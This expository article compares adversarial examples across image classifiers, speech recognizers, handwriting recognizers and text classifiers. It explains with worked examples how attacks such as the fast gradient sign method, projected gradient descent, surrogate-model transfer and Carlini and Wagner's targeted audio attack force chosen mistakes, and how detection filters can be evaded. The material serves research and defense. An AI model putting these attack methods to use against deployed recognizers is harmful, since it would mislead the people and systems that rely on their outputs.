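# Adversarial examples in speech, handwriting and text recognition compared with image classification

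## What adversarial examples are, for images, handwriting, speech and text

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed so that a trained model makes a mistake, while a person still reads, hears or sees it as before. In the standard example, a neural network correctly names the object in a photograph, an attacker adds a pattern too faint for a viewer to notice, and the network then labels the photograph "ostrich". Researchers first studied the effect mainly in image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed set of labels. They have since produced it in speech recognizers, handwriting recognizers and text classifiers. It is less clear whether all four have the same weakness or several different ones. This matters in practice because a defense built for images is more likely to help elsewhere if the weakness is the same.

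A neural network can be thought of as a long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, software feeds the network labelled examples and adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the output is from the correct answer. Attackers use the same loss but adjust the input instead of the parameters.

### The 2013 papers

Two groups reported the effect in 2013, both using handwritten digits. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (published in 2013, reposted in 2017), Biggio, Corona and colleagues altered an image of a "3" until a classifier labelled it a "7". The image came from MNIST, a standard collection of scanned digits, each 28 by 28 grey pixels. The classifier was a linear support vector machine, an older kind of model that multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Each of the 784 pixels had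 a value from 0 to 255, and the attack could change them by at most 5,000 grey levels in total, which is 2.5% of the difference between an all-black image and an all-white one. The altered digit looked only slightly like a 7. Biggio and colleagues called the digits a toy example. Their main target was software that detects malicious PDF files, and their work continued earlier research on evading spam filters.

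In the same year, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found the effect in deep neural networks and named it in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They used images from MNIST, ImageNet (a large collection of labelled photographs) and YouTube. For a given image, they searched for the smallest change that would produce a label they had chosen, such as "ostrich" for every photograph in one set. They report always finding a change that was hard to see.

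Their digits also showed that the direction of a change matters far more than its size, so the errors can't be explained simply by networks being bad with noisy pictures. On a scale where a pixel runs from 0 to 1, a typical change of about 0.06 per pixel brought accuracy on the altered digits to zero. Random noise about sixteen times larger left the digits hardly readable to people, yet 51% of them still got the right label.

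Handwriting was there from the start, then, though only in its simplest form: single digits, already cut out and treated as small pictures.

### What each system receives and returns

An image classifier receives a grid of numbers, one per pixel for a grey image and three per pixel for a colour one. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) scales each number to lie between 0 and 1, as does most of this literature. The network returns a probability for each possible label, of which there are ten for digits and 1,000 for ImageNet, and the label with the highest probability is the answer.

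An offline handwriting recognizer takes an image of the writing as input. When it reads one character at a time, it works like an image classifier, with characters as the classes. Online handwriting is recorded as a sequence of pen positions, for example by a tablet. It has no background pixels to alter, so an attacker can only move, add or remove points on the pen's path.

Speech recognition differs more from image classification. *Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018) attacks Mozilla's implementation of DeepSpeech, a recognizer typical of its time. The system receives 16,000 sound samples a second, each a whole number between −32,768 and 32,767. A preprocessing step turns these into 50 frames a second, and for every frame the network returns a probability for each letter, for the space, and for a blank marker. A decoder then makes the transcript by merging repeated characters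 and deleting the blanks, so that the frames "a, a, b, blank, blank, b" become "abb". Many different frame sequences give the same transcript, and the training loss adds up the probabilities of all of them. The possible transcripts are too many to list, unlike the ten digits, because their number grows exponentially with the length of the recording.

A text classifier takes in a sequence of discrete symbols rather than measurements. Software typically cuts the text into word pieces (whole words or fragments of them), looks up each piece's embedding, the vector of numbers that represents it in the model, and passes the embeddings through the network to get one label, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. *HotFlip* (2017), an attack on text classifiers, works with single characters instead and represents each one as a row of zeros with a single 1 in that character's position.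 An attacker can change a pixel from 0.50 to 0.51 but cannot type a letter that is 1% of the way from "a" to "b", because in either scheme there are no symbols between one and the next.

### What the attacker wants, knows and may change

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask every study to state a threat model, which specifies the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Without one, the claim that a model can be fooled is too vague to test.

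Attacks differ mainly in whether they are untargeted, needing only a wrong output, or targeted, forcing one chosen output. How much this matters depends on the number of possible outputs. With two labels, the goals are the same because there is only one wrong answer. With 1,000 labels, some targets are much easier to reach than others, so Carlini and Wagner's image paper reports results for a random target, the easiest target and the hardest. In speech, an untargeted success can be worthless, as when "test sentence" is transcribed as "test sentense", an example from their audio paper. In that paper, they count an attack as successful only if the transcript matches the chosen phrase character for character.

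A white-box attacker knows the model's parameters, while a black-box attacker sees at most its outputs. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds a "gray-box" category for partial knowledge and a "no-box" category for an attacker with no direct access. It describes white-box testing as the most common because it permits the strongest attacks. Carlini and colleagues defend white-box testing with Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the attacker knows how it works. A defender may keep a small secret, such as a key, provided that it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. For the same reason, they insist on testing with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defense they face.

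Not knowing the target model's parameters is not much of an obstacle to an attacker who can build a surrogate model. Biggio and colleagues already described a procedure in which the attacker collects data of the same kind, labels it using the target model, trains a surrogate on those labels, and attacks the surrogate.

Limits on the attacker's capability define what counts as a "small" change. Given an original input x, a distance measure D and a perturbation budget ε, Carlini and colleagues define x' as an adversarial example if D(x, x') ≤ ε and the model misclassifies x'. (Papers differ on whether the model must have classified x correctly.) The definition includes no human judgment and relies on the assumption that a change within the budget leaves the true answer the same. That assumption must be justified separately for pixels, sound and words.

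The definition also excludes some similar attacks, such as hidden voice commands, which are noises that a speech recognizer transcribes as an instruction although people do not hear speech in them. Carlini and Wagner do not count these as adversarial examples because they resemble no original recording. Success rates from different threat models are not directly comparable, and *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of models that act in the physical world, gives the same warning about attacks on such systems.

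### The gradient and the fast gradient sign method

Training adjusts each parameter according to how the loss would change if that parameter increased slightly. An algorithm called backpropagation computes these rates of change for all parameters in one backward pass through the network. The same pass can continue back to the input and compute how fast the loss would change if each pixel became slightly brighter, or each sound sample slightly higher. These rates make up the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which has 784 entries for an MNIST digit and 16,000 for a second of speech.

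Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned the gradient into a one-line attack, the fast gradient sign method:

x' = x + ε · sign(gradient)

The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry, +1 or −1. Every pixel therefore moves by exactly ε, up where a brighter pixel raises the loss and down where a darker one does. Here is one step on an image of three pixels, with ε = 0.1 and invented gradients:

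| Pixel | Original value | Gradient | Sign | New value | Estimated rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | +1 | 0.60 | 0.080 |
| 2 | 0.20 | −0.30 | −1 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.05 | +1 | 1.00 | 0.005 |

The estimated rise is the gradient times the change, summed over the three pixels, which gives 0.115. If the attacker had brightened all three pixels by 0.1, the second pixel's contribution would have been negative and the total would have been 0.055. Moving the third pixel the full distance adds only 0.005, but the budget here caps each pixel separately, so the others can still move just as far. A real image has thousands of such pixels, and their small contributions add up. Goodfellow and colleagues based a general explanation of adversarial examples on that sum.

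This crude method works on both photographs and handwritten digits. It changed a network's label for an ImageNet photograph with ε equal to the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. On MNIST, with ε = 0.25, a simple one-layer classifier got 99.9% of the altered digits wrong. A deeper network got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. Altering pixels by a quarter of their full range would greatly change a photograph, but MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or paper, and Goodfellow and colleagues note that people read the altered digits without difficulty.

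In a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the desired label and steps against the gradient, x' = x − ε · sign(gradient), to lower that loss. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review, gives both the untargeted and targeted versions and adds the condition that the new pixel values must stay between 0 and 1.

### Projected gradient descent

The table trusts a gradient measured at the starting point for the whole length of the step. In a deep network the gradient changes along the way. The remedy is to take a shorter step, measure again, and repeat. After each step the attack checks whether any pixel has strayed beyond the budget and, if so, moves it back to the limit. That last operation is the projection in projected gradient descent:

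xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(gradient at xₜ) )

Here α is the length of one step and Π is the projection back into the permitted region around the original x. (The method is called "descent" although it raises the loss, because it descends on the negative of the loss.) Take the same three pixels, with ε still 0.1 and α = 0.06. The first step gives 0.56, 0.14 and 0.96. Suppose the third sign of the gradient then flips, so that the signs are +, − and −. The second step gives 0.62, 0.08 and 0.90, and the projection pulls the first two pixels back to 0.60 and 0.10. The third pixel is back at its original value, whereas the one-step method would have left it at 1.00, a change in the wrong direction for the attacker.

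Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made this the standard test for image models in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. On MNIST they allowed a change of 0.3 per pixel and took 40 steps of 0.01. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, they allowed 8 levels out of 255 and took 7 steps of 2. Biggio and colleagues had already used a cycle of stepping and projecting in 2013, but Mądry and colleagues added evidence that it is hard to beat. They started the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses were close together, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients will do much better. Their experiments concern pixels, which, unlike words, can take any value within the cap.

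Gradient attacks can also stall for reasons unrelated to safety. When Biggio and colleagues attacked classifiers of PDF files, neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade than support vector machines. The networks' output was nearly flat over wide regions, so the gradient was too close to zero to guide the attack. Adding a term that pulled each malicious file towards known harmless ones let the attack continue.

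### Perturbation budgets

Carlini and Wagner's image paper defines the three usual measures for images. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel. The L2 distance is the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L0 distance is the number of pixels that changed. The one-step attack in the table has an L∞ distance of 0.1, an L2 distance of about 0.17 and an L0 distance of 3. Turning a single pixel from black to white has a distance of 1 on all three measures, so it is a larger change than the attack by L∞ and L2 but a smaller one by L0.

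Carlini and Wagner fooled one ImageNet network by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. No one can see this change, even though it may affect every pixel. They decline to say which measure of distortion is best, because none matches human perception. A budget, or limit on the size of the change, can also be so large that the definition of an adversarial example no longer makes sense. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey, which nobody can classify, yet an earlier paper had reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7. Carlini and colleagues grant that budgets match real threats poorly, but still think them useful because a model that fails against small, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail against less restricted ones.

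Speech researchers adapted the L∞ measure to loudness by expressing it in decibels. Carlini and Wagner subtract the peak level of the original recording from that of the added sound, so the result is negative when the added sound is quieter. Their first attack averaged −31 decibels, which means that the added sound peaked at about 3% of the height of the original. They compare this to the difference between a quiet room's background noise and a person talking. Other studies cap the change in raw sample values. *WaveGuard* (2021), a paper on defending speech recognizers, lists caps of 100 and 400 in earlier attacks and begins its own tests at 500. With a fixed cap, the loudness of the added sound relative to the speech depends on the recording. An addition that peaks at 100 is 40 decibels below a recording that peaks at 10,000, but only 20 below one that peaks at 1,000.

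For text, the nearest equivalent is the number of edited words. Biggio and colleagues suggested this measure for spam, where an attacker who rewrites too much loses the message. But a low count is a weak guarantee, because even one edit can alter the meaning. Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, give the example of changing Shakespeare's "a summer's day" to "a winter's day". They set four conditions for an altered text: it must keep the meaning, stay grammatical, overlap with the original in its characters, and arouse no suspicion. Whether a change arouses suspicion depends on the setting. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) gives the example of an academic paper in modern English in which one word has been replaced with its Elizabethan synonym. The meaning and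 grammar are intact, but any reader would notice the word.

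## Two views: one shared weakness or several separate ones

Researchers who attack speech, handwriting and text models mostly borrow their methods from image research, and these methods often succeed. All these networks may share one weakness, which researchers happened to notice first in images. Or each medium may have its own weaknesses, which look alike only because researchers search for them in the same way. Both views are still current, and some papers draw on both. *SoundBreak* (2026), a study of audio attacks on models that combine three kinds of input, repeats the general explanation that Goodfellow and colleagues gave in 2014. It then lists difficulties specific to sound, namely its structure in time, the limits of hearing, and unpredictable physical conditions.

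### The case for one weakness

Goodfellow and colleagues locate the fault in how networks learn. Their argument starts with a very simple model that multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the input has n numbers, the weights have an average size of m, and an attacker may move each number by at most ε. If the attacker moves every number in the direction that its weight favours, the total rises by

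ε · m · n

The cap on each number stays the same as the input gets longer, but the effect on the total grows. With invented values of ε = 0.01 and m = 0.1, the total rises by 0.78 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit and by 16 for the 16,000 samples in a second of speech. Random noise of the same size changes the total much less, because its upward and downward changes mostly cancel out.

This arithmetic applies to any kind of data, not only images, as long as the input is long and the model is roughly linear, meaning that its output changes in proportion to its input. Deep networks are not linear overall, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that engineers deliberately design them to behave in nearly linear ways because that makes them easier to train. They write that "models that are easy to optimize are easy to perturb." One of their examples of a nearly linear design is the LSTM (long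 short-term memory), a recurrent network that reads a sequence step by step and carries a memory forward as it goes. DeepSpeech, the speech recognizer that Carlini and Wagner attacked, uses LSTMs.

They also tried a radial basis function network, which is not linear at all and responds strongly only to inputs close to points it has learned. It still got 55.4% of the attacked digits wrong, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%. Such networks generalize poorly, however, and the deeper versions were hard to train. This fits the argument, since the model that resisted attack was also difficult to use.

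An attacker does not need a nearly linear model if the model is differentiable, meaning that software can calculate how a slight change in the input changes the output. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, pointed out that the fast gradient sign method then works on recurrent networks too, provided that the inputs can take any value. A recurrent network feeds its earlier state back into itself, and they handled this loop by "unfolding" the network, or writing out a copy of it for each step of the sequence. Backpropagation can then pass through the copies as it passes through the layers of an image classifier. They tried the method in a single example, on invented sequences of numbers, and altered two chosen output values, mainly by changing two input values. They left systematic measurement to later work.

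Adversarial examples also transfer between neural networks and other kinds of classifier. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, hypothesized that transfer is strong across machine learning techniques. They compared neural networks with four older kinds of classifier, including support vector machines and decision trees. A support vector machine misclassified 91% of the digits they had altered to fool logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. They also attacked classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, using a surrogate model trained with 800 queries, and the two services misclassified 96% and 89% of the altered inputs. If models that work so differently make the same mistakes, the cause is probably something they share, such as what they learn from the data.

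The results were less uniform than the hypothesis suggests. The neural network was the most resistant model, and it misclassified between 0.8% and 38% of the altered digits, depending on which model the researchers had used to craft them. The comparison between techniques used only MNIST digits, so it supports a claim about many kinds of model but can't show that the same holds for many kinds of input.

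In the slides for a 2018 talk on their speech attack, Carlini and Wagner say they want to distinguish the properties of adversarial examples on images from those of adversarial examples in general. For images, they had searched for an input close to the original with a low loss for the target label. For speech, the only change they describe as necessary was switching to the loss used to train speech recognizers, though they acknowledge some tuning and thousands of iterations as well. They conclude that most of what researchers know about adversarial examples applies to audio "without significant modification".

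### Text has no small steps

One argument that the weaknesses are separate is that text consists of discrete symbols, so a gradient attack cannot change it in small steps.

If an attacker can replace 20 words in a review and has 8 acceptable alternatives for each, every position has nine options, counting the original word. The review then has 9²⁰, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁹, possible versions. A computer that tested a million versions a second would need about 385,000 years to try them all.

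The size of that number matters less, though, than how well the gradient predicts the effect of a change. An image of 784 mid-grey pixels has 3⁷⁸⁴ versions, about 10³⁷⁴, if each pixel can stay as it is or move one grey level up or down. Attackers cope with this easily because the gradient shows which way to move every pixel at once and remains fairly accurate over such a short distance. Replacing "dull" with "slow" is a jump from one embedding to another, and a gradient measured at "dull" may be a poor guide to what the model does at "slow".

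Attackers can also search for a text that works without trying every version, by testing each single replacement, keeping the best, and repeating. In the example, this takes 160 trials in the first round, 152 in the second, and at most 1,680 altogether. But this method can miss two replacements that work only in combination, so a failed search would not prove that the review is safe.

Papernot and colleagues ran into the problem in their own work on recurrent networks. Besides sequences of numbers, they attacked a classifier of film reviews, and they acknowledge that text posed a difficulty that earlier image attacks had not faced, because the set of legitimate word embeddings is finite. They used the gradient to find the direction in which each number in a word's embedding should move. They then looked through a dictionary of 10,000 words for the one that lay most nearly in that direction.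 Here is the idea with invented embeddings of three numbers, where the attack calls for the first number to rise, the second to fall and the third to rise:

| Word | Embedding | Change from "poor" | Directions that match |
|---|---|---|---|
| poor (original) | 0.4, −0.2, 0.1 | none | none |
| fine | 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 | up, up, up | 2 of 3 |
| excellent | 0.9, −0.7, 0.5 | up, down, up | 3 of 3 |

The procedure selects "excellent". It takes no account of how far away the new word is or what it means.

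The attack changed about 9 words in an average review of 71 and fooled the classifier on all 2,000 reviews that Papernot and colleagues had used to train it. Before the attack, the classifier labelled all of these reviews correctly, compared with 78% of new reviews. One altered review reads "Excellent wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night", with "Excellent" replacing "I". Using the gradient, the attack found a word that changes the label, as one would expect if the weakness is shared. But nobody would write the resulting sentence, and an image attack that made such obvious changes would count as a failure. Papernot and colleagues leave grammar and meaning to future work.

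*Improving Generalizability and Undetectability for Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Pre-trained Models* (2025) applies one attack method to models that embed several kinds of input in a common space. Attacks through text succeeded noticeably less often than attacks through images, while attacks through sound did about as well as those through images. The paper attributes the result for sound to audio signals being continuous. This suggests that the important division is between text and the other media, rather than between images and everything else. However, the sound tasks involved classifying recordings or matching them with captions, not transcribing speech.

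### What people notice

Faint noise in a photograph can pass for texture, but Tamura, Iwana and Lee (2026) argue in *Adversarial Attacks on Online Handwriting using Salience-based Temporal Editing* that researchers should not assume the same for other inputs. They work with pen paths, which are smooth because a hand cannot jerk back and forth between one recorded point and the next.

Suppose four successive points on a rising stroke have heights of 0.00, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06, on a scale from −1 to 1. An attacker may move each by up to 0.1, the cap that Tamura and colleagues used for digits and Latin letters. If the gradient's signs alternate, the new heights are 0.10, −0.08, 0.14 and −0.04, and the stroke becomes a zigzag. Tamura and colleagues therefore propose an attack that instead inserts and deletes points along the path. This changes the sequence the model receives but leaves the drawn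 shape mostly intact.

*SoK* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020), a survey of attacks on systems that transcribe speech or identify speakers, makes the broadest case for treating speech separately. It rejects as "demonstrably untrue" the view that these systems are just another application of neural networks, to which earlier work on attacks applies directly. Some of its reasons concern how hearing differs from sight. For example, people cannot hear sounds above about 20,000 cycles a second, and perceived loudness does not rise in proportion to a sound's intensity. People also use context and memory to follow speech through noise.

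Speech recognizers imitate some of this with processing steps that experts wrote by hand. A typical system removes high frequencies, cuts the recording into overlapping frames of about 20 milliseconds, and measures the strength of each frequency in each frame. It then gives more weight to the frequencies that matter most for speech, compresses the loudness scale, and throws away the remaining detail. Image classifiers nearly always work on raw pixels.

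The preprocessing steps imitate the ear imperfectly, and Abdullah and colleagues describe attacks that exploit the mismatch. These attacks use ordinary signal processing and need little knowledge of the network behind the steps. This is a serious objection to the idea of one shared weakness, because a fault in preprocessing code written by people cannot come from how a network learns. The objection is limited, though, because the attack they cite hides commands in noise, so it is closer to the hidden voice commands that Carlini and Wagner exclude than to a slightly altered recording.

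A reader can see every word an attacker changes in a text, so the attack has to rely on the reader understanding the text as before.

Supporters of the shared-weakness view can reply that these differences concern human perception rather than networks. If a tiny change in the input produces a large change in the output, the network is unstable whether or not a person would notice the change. This is a fair argument about the cause of the errors but a weaker one about security, where an attack that everyone notices may be useless. The two sides are partly answering different questions, and the evidence can support a single cause while still showing very different risks.

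### A transcript instead of a label

*WaveGuard* argues that a targeted attack is harder on speech because the recognizer returns a whole transcript. The attacker has to control the output at every time step, and in a recurrent network the prediction for one frame also depends on other frames.

A small chance of failure in each frame can add up. If an attack produced a suitable character in each frame with a probability of 99%, independently of the other frames, then at 50 frames a second it would get a whole second right 61% of the time and five seconds right only 8% of the time. These are not estimates of real success rates, because real frames are not independent and an attacker optimizes them together.

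*WaveGuard* makes the attack harder by transcribing a recording twice, once as it arrived and once after filtering, and raising an alarm if the transcripts differ. To escape detection, the attacker needs both versions to give the target phrase, whereas two versions of an image need only give the same wrong label.

Early attacks on speech recognition seemed to support this view. Houdini, the best targeted method before Carlini and Wagner's, could only make a system transcribe phrases that sounded similar to the original. The Houdini paper concluded that targeted attacks "seem to be much more challenging" for speech than for vision. Carlini and Wagner quote that remark in their 2018 paper and then report an attack that can produce any phrase they choose. This works because the training loss for speech reduces the whole transcript to a single number, which gradient descent can lower. The output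 structure makes the search longer and more delicate but does not prevent it.

Abdullah and colleagues also say that unfolding a recurrent network complicates the search for a good perturbation, because the attacker has to consider all the time steps together. Papernot and colleagues had presented the same procedure in 2016 as what made their attack possible. Both descriptions can be correct, since unfolding lets the attacker calculate a gradient but doesn't guarantee that the gradient is easy to follow.

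### Why Carlini appears on both sides

In the talk, Carlini and Wagner conclude that most image findings apply to audio. In their paper on the same attack, they claim "preliminary evidence that audio adversarial examples have different properties from those on images". The two statements are about different things, so they don't contradict each other.

The talk mainly covers whether attacks exist and whether the same method finds them, while the paper reports a difference in why they exist. On images, a single step along the gradient is often enough to cause an error, and Goodfellow and colleagues took this as evidence for their linear explanation. On speech, Carlini and Wagner found that one step could not produce a chosen transcript. The loss fell at first and then levelled off, but an attack with many steps succeeded. They attribute this to the preprocessing and the many rounds of LSTM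 computation, and conclude that linearity does not hold for audio.

The method can carry over even if the explanation does not. Gradient descent often works on functions that are far from linear, which is why engineers can use it to train deep networks.

The disagreement with Goodfellow and colleagues is also narrower than it first appears. They name LSTMs as an example of networks that are too linear, while Carlini and Wagner consider them too non-linear. But the error rates that Goodfellow and colleagues reported for the one-step method came from untargeted attacks, and Carlini and Wagner found that one step was also enough for an untargeted attack on speech. The method failed at the harder task of forcing a particular phrase. This shows that a linear approximation is not good enough for that task, but near-linearity may still contribute to speech recognition errors.

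The talk and the paper both leave transfer and defenses as open questions, though the paper states the expectation that a method that makes a neural network robust should improve its resistance in all domains, not just on images. The talk's slides add that nobody had yet produced audio adversarial examples against speech recognizers built with older machine learning methods. This leaves a gap in the evidence that every kind of model shares the weakness, although in 2018 the absence of such examples may only have meant that few people had tried.

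Nicolas Papernot has also published on both sides. He led the 2016 transfer study and co-wrote the 2020 survey by Abdullah and colleagues, which reports that optimized attacks on speech almost never transfer. According to the survey, transfer was extremely unlikely even between two copies of one system trained separately with the same data and settings. The earlier hypothesis was about transfer between different machine learning techniques, and the experiments behind it used digits. The later finding therefore limits the scope of the hypothesis but doesn't contradict the results on digits.

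### Four predictions

One successful attack on a speech or text model can't decide between the two views, because both allow for it. They lead to different expectations in four areas:

| What to test | If the weakness is shared | If the weaknesses are separate |
|---|---|---|
| Small budgets | Attacks exist in every domain | Some domains, especially text, require noticeable changes |
| Explanation | One account of how networks learn fits all domains | Preprocessing, discrete symbols and output format matter as much |
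| Transfer between models | Crafted inputs transfer in every domain | Transfer may be common for images and rare elsewhere |
| Defenses | Methods developed for images help elsewhere | Each domain needs its own, and methods that fail on images may work |

If small changes to the input could fool models in every domain, that would be only modest evidence for a shared weakness, because unrelated faults could have the same effect. It would be stronger evidence against a shared weakness if careful attackers found no such changes in one of the domains.

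The linear explanation is easier to test because it relates the size of the change an attacker needs to the length of the input. The letters in Tamura and colleagues' experiments have 50 points with two coordinates each, or 100 numbers, while a 71-word review in Papernot and colleagues' classifier has 9,088. Other things being equal, a letter should need a larger change to each number than a review. The review is not a clean test, though, because an attacker can't adjust its numbers one by one.

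Handwriting offers a better comparison because the same character can be recorded as an image or as a pen path. Under both views, offline recognizers, which use images, should fail much as other image classifiers do. If online recognizers, which use pen paths, fail differently, the difference is more likely due to the form of the input than to the task of reading characters.

Transfer here means that an adversarial example made for one speech recognizer also fools another, or that one made for one text classifier also fools another. Neither side expects an altered photograph to fool a speech recognizer. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that transfer occurs because models trained for the same task learn similar functions, so a change that pushes one model towards an error tends to push the others the same way. If transfer were rare in speech, each recognizer could still have the weakness, but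 it would be harder to argue that the recognizers learn similar functions.

The distinction between the two views matters most in practice for defenses. If the weakness is shared, adversarial training should carry over readily between domains, because it needs little more than a way to generate attacked inputs during learning. Input filters could instead work better in some domains than in others. Attackers who know about a filter have repeatedly defeated it on images, but *WaveGuard* argues that some filters may hold up better on speech, where the attacker has to preserve an entire transcript.

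## Whether speech recognizers can be steered as easily as image classifiers

The first targeted attacks on a deep speech recognizer mostly failed to produce the transcriptions the attackers wanted. In *Houdini*, Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017) attacked a network modelled on DeepSpeech 2. They easily made it transcribe speech wrongly, and the changes to the audio were hard to hear. In a test with about 100 people, listeners could tell an altered clip from the original 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

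The attackers found it harder to make the recognizer produce a chosen transcript than to make it produce a wrong one. For a recording of "a great saint saint Francis Xavier", they wanted "a green thank saint frenzier" and got "a green thanked saint fredstus savia". That was one of the better results, because the target sounded like the original. When the target sounded different, the transcript came out wrong but not necessarily any closer to the target.

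Cisse and colleagues called speech harder to steer than vision, but their vision systems located a person's joints in a picture or labelled every pixel, rather than classifying whole images. They got a pixel-labelling network to outline a cartoon character that was not in the photograph. The network's output has far more parts than a transcript, so output size alone can't explain why speech was harder to steer.

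The method Cisse and colleagues used, Houdini, may have had more to do with it. They distrusted the usual training loss for speech recognizers because nobody had proved that it tracks word errors. The word error rate counts wrong, missing and extra words, and a count changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. Houdini multiplies the count by a smooth factor that depends on how strongly the model prefers its own transcript to the correct one. In untargeted attacks at their smallest budget, Houdini caused a word error rate 2.3 times as high as the training loss did. But a year later, Carlini and Wagner used the training loss to make a recognizer output any phrase they chose.

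### Connectionist temporal classification

That loss is connectionist temporal classification, or CTC. A transcript records what a person said but not when, so the training data doesn't show which frame of sound should produce which letter. CTC therefore adds up the probabilities of every possible timing of the transcript.

Each timing is an alignment, a sequence of one symbol per frame that gives the phrase once the decoder has merged repeats and deleted blanks. Suppose a recording has three frames and the network gives these invented probabilities:

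| Frame | "a" | "b" | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Five alignments produce "ab", and the probability of each is the product of its three entries:

| Alignment | Probability |
|---|---|
| a, a, b | 0.126 |
| a, b, b | 0.126 |
| a, b, blank | 0.063 |
| a, blank, b | 0.168 |
| blank, a, b | 0.036 |

The total is 0.519, and the CTC loss is its negative logarithm, 0.66. A real recording has far too many alignments to list, but a standard algorithm computes the sum without listing them.

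Now suppose an attacker wants "bb". Only the alignment "b, blank, b" produces this, because without the blank the two letters would merge. Its probability is 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.024, so the loss is 3.73. If the attacker alters the sound so that the first frame gives "b" a probability of 0.8, the loss falls to 1.65. The most probable symbols in the three frames are now "b", blank and "b", so a greedy decoder, which takes the top symbol in every frame, outputs "bb".

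The attack has worked even though the loss is well above zero, but only against that decoder. A beam-search decoder adds up the probabilities of all the alignments that collapse to each phrase. It would print "b", whose six alignments total 0.363, rather than "bb", at 0.192. Both the nonzero loss and the dependence on the decoder affected Carlini and Wagner's results.

### Carlini and Wagner's attack

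Carlini and Wagner looked for an added sound δ that makes the following sum as small as possible:

‖δ‖² + c · CTC loss(x + δ, target phrase)

Here x is the original recording, ‖δ‖² is the sum of the squared changes to its samples, and c sets how much reaching the phrase matters compared with keeping the changes quiet. The peak of δ must also stay below a loudness limit, which starts high. Each time the search reaches the phrase, the program lowers the limit and continues from the current δ, until it can find no quieter solution. Carlini and Wagner adopted the shrinking limit because a search that minimizes the peak directly tends to oscillate around a solution without settling.

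An attacker who altered the network's preprocessed input directly would still have to find a sound that produces the altered input. Carlini and Wagner instead treated the preprocessing as extra layers of the network. They passed the gradient from the loss back through the LSTM layers and the frequency calculations to the individual audio samples, and adjusted the whole recording at once. An earlier attack with hidden voice commands built its sounds one frame at a time.

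Researchers took the first 100 test clips from Mozilla's Common Voice, a public collection of recorded sentences, and chose ten wrong transcripts at random as targets for each. All 1,000 attacks succeeded. The added sound averaged −31 decibels relative to the original, but its level varied widely. The 95% range ran from −45 decibels, less than 1/170 of the original's peak, to −15 decibels, which is more than a sixth of that peak and hardly faint.

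Minimizing the CTC loss makes the changes to the audio louder than necessary. In the "bb" example, the loss would keep falling if the blank and the last "b" became more probable, even though the greedy decoder already outputs the target. Carlini and Wagner therefore wrote a second loss that compares the target symbol in each frame with the most probable other symbol and drops to zero once the target is more probable. Each frame also has its own weight, so that one difficult letter doesn't force louder changes everywhere. This loss needs a fixed alignment, which they took from the result of the first attack. The average loudness fell to −38 decibels, but a loss of zero guarantees the target only under greedy decoding. A beam-search decoder often output something close to the target instead.

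They also tried harder and easier tasks:

| Original sound | Target | Level of the added sound | Share of the original's peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | A chosen phrase, CTC loss | −31 dB on average | 1/35 |
| Speech | A chosen phrase, second loss | −38 dB on average | 1/80 |
| Speech | 50 characters per second, the most DeepSpeech can print | −18 dB on average | 1/8 |
| Classical music | A chosen phrase | −20 dB on average | 1/10 |
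| Speech | Silence | Below −45 dB | Less than 1/170 |

Removing words from a transcript takes much less distortion than adding them. Carlini and Wagner think this partly explains why long recordings were easier to attack than short ones, since the attacker can silence the sounds that don't fit the target and keep the rest. Each extra character in the target required about 0.1 decibels more distortion.

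An attacker with full access can control a speech recognizer as reliably as an image classifier, but doing so takes more work. One attack ran for up to 5,000 steps and took about an hour per recording on one graphics card, or a few minutes each when the card handled ten at once.

Carlini and Wagner also had the advantage of knowing all of DeepSpeech's parameters and feeding it the altered file directly. Faint random noise destroyed the chosen transcript. They could make examples that withstood such noise, but the perturbation had to be about 10 decibels louder, or about 15 decibels louder to withstand MP3 compression. None of their examples worked when played through a loudspeaker and recorded by a microphone.

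### Hiding the change under the speech

Decibels measure how strong the added sound is, not whether people notice it. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019), Qin, Carlini and colleagues played listeners single clips and asked whether they heard any background noise. Listeners reported noise in 19% of unaltered clips and 66% of clips made with Carlini and Wagner's earlier attack, so that attack was often audible.

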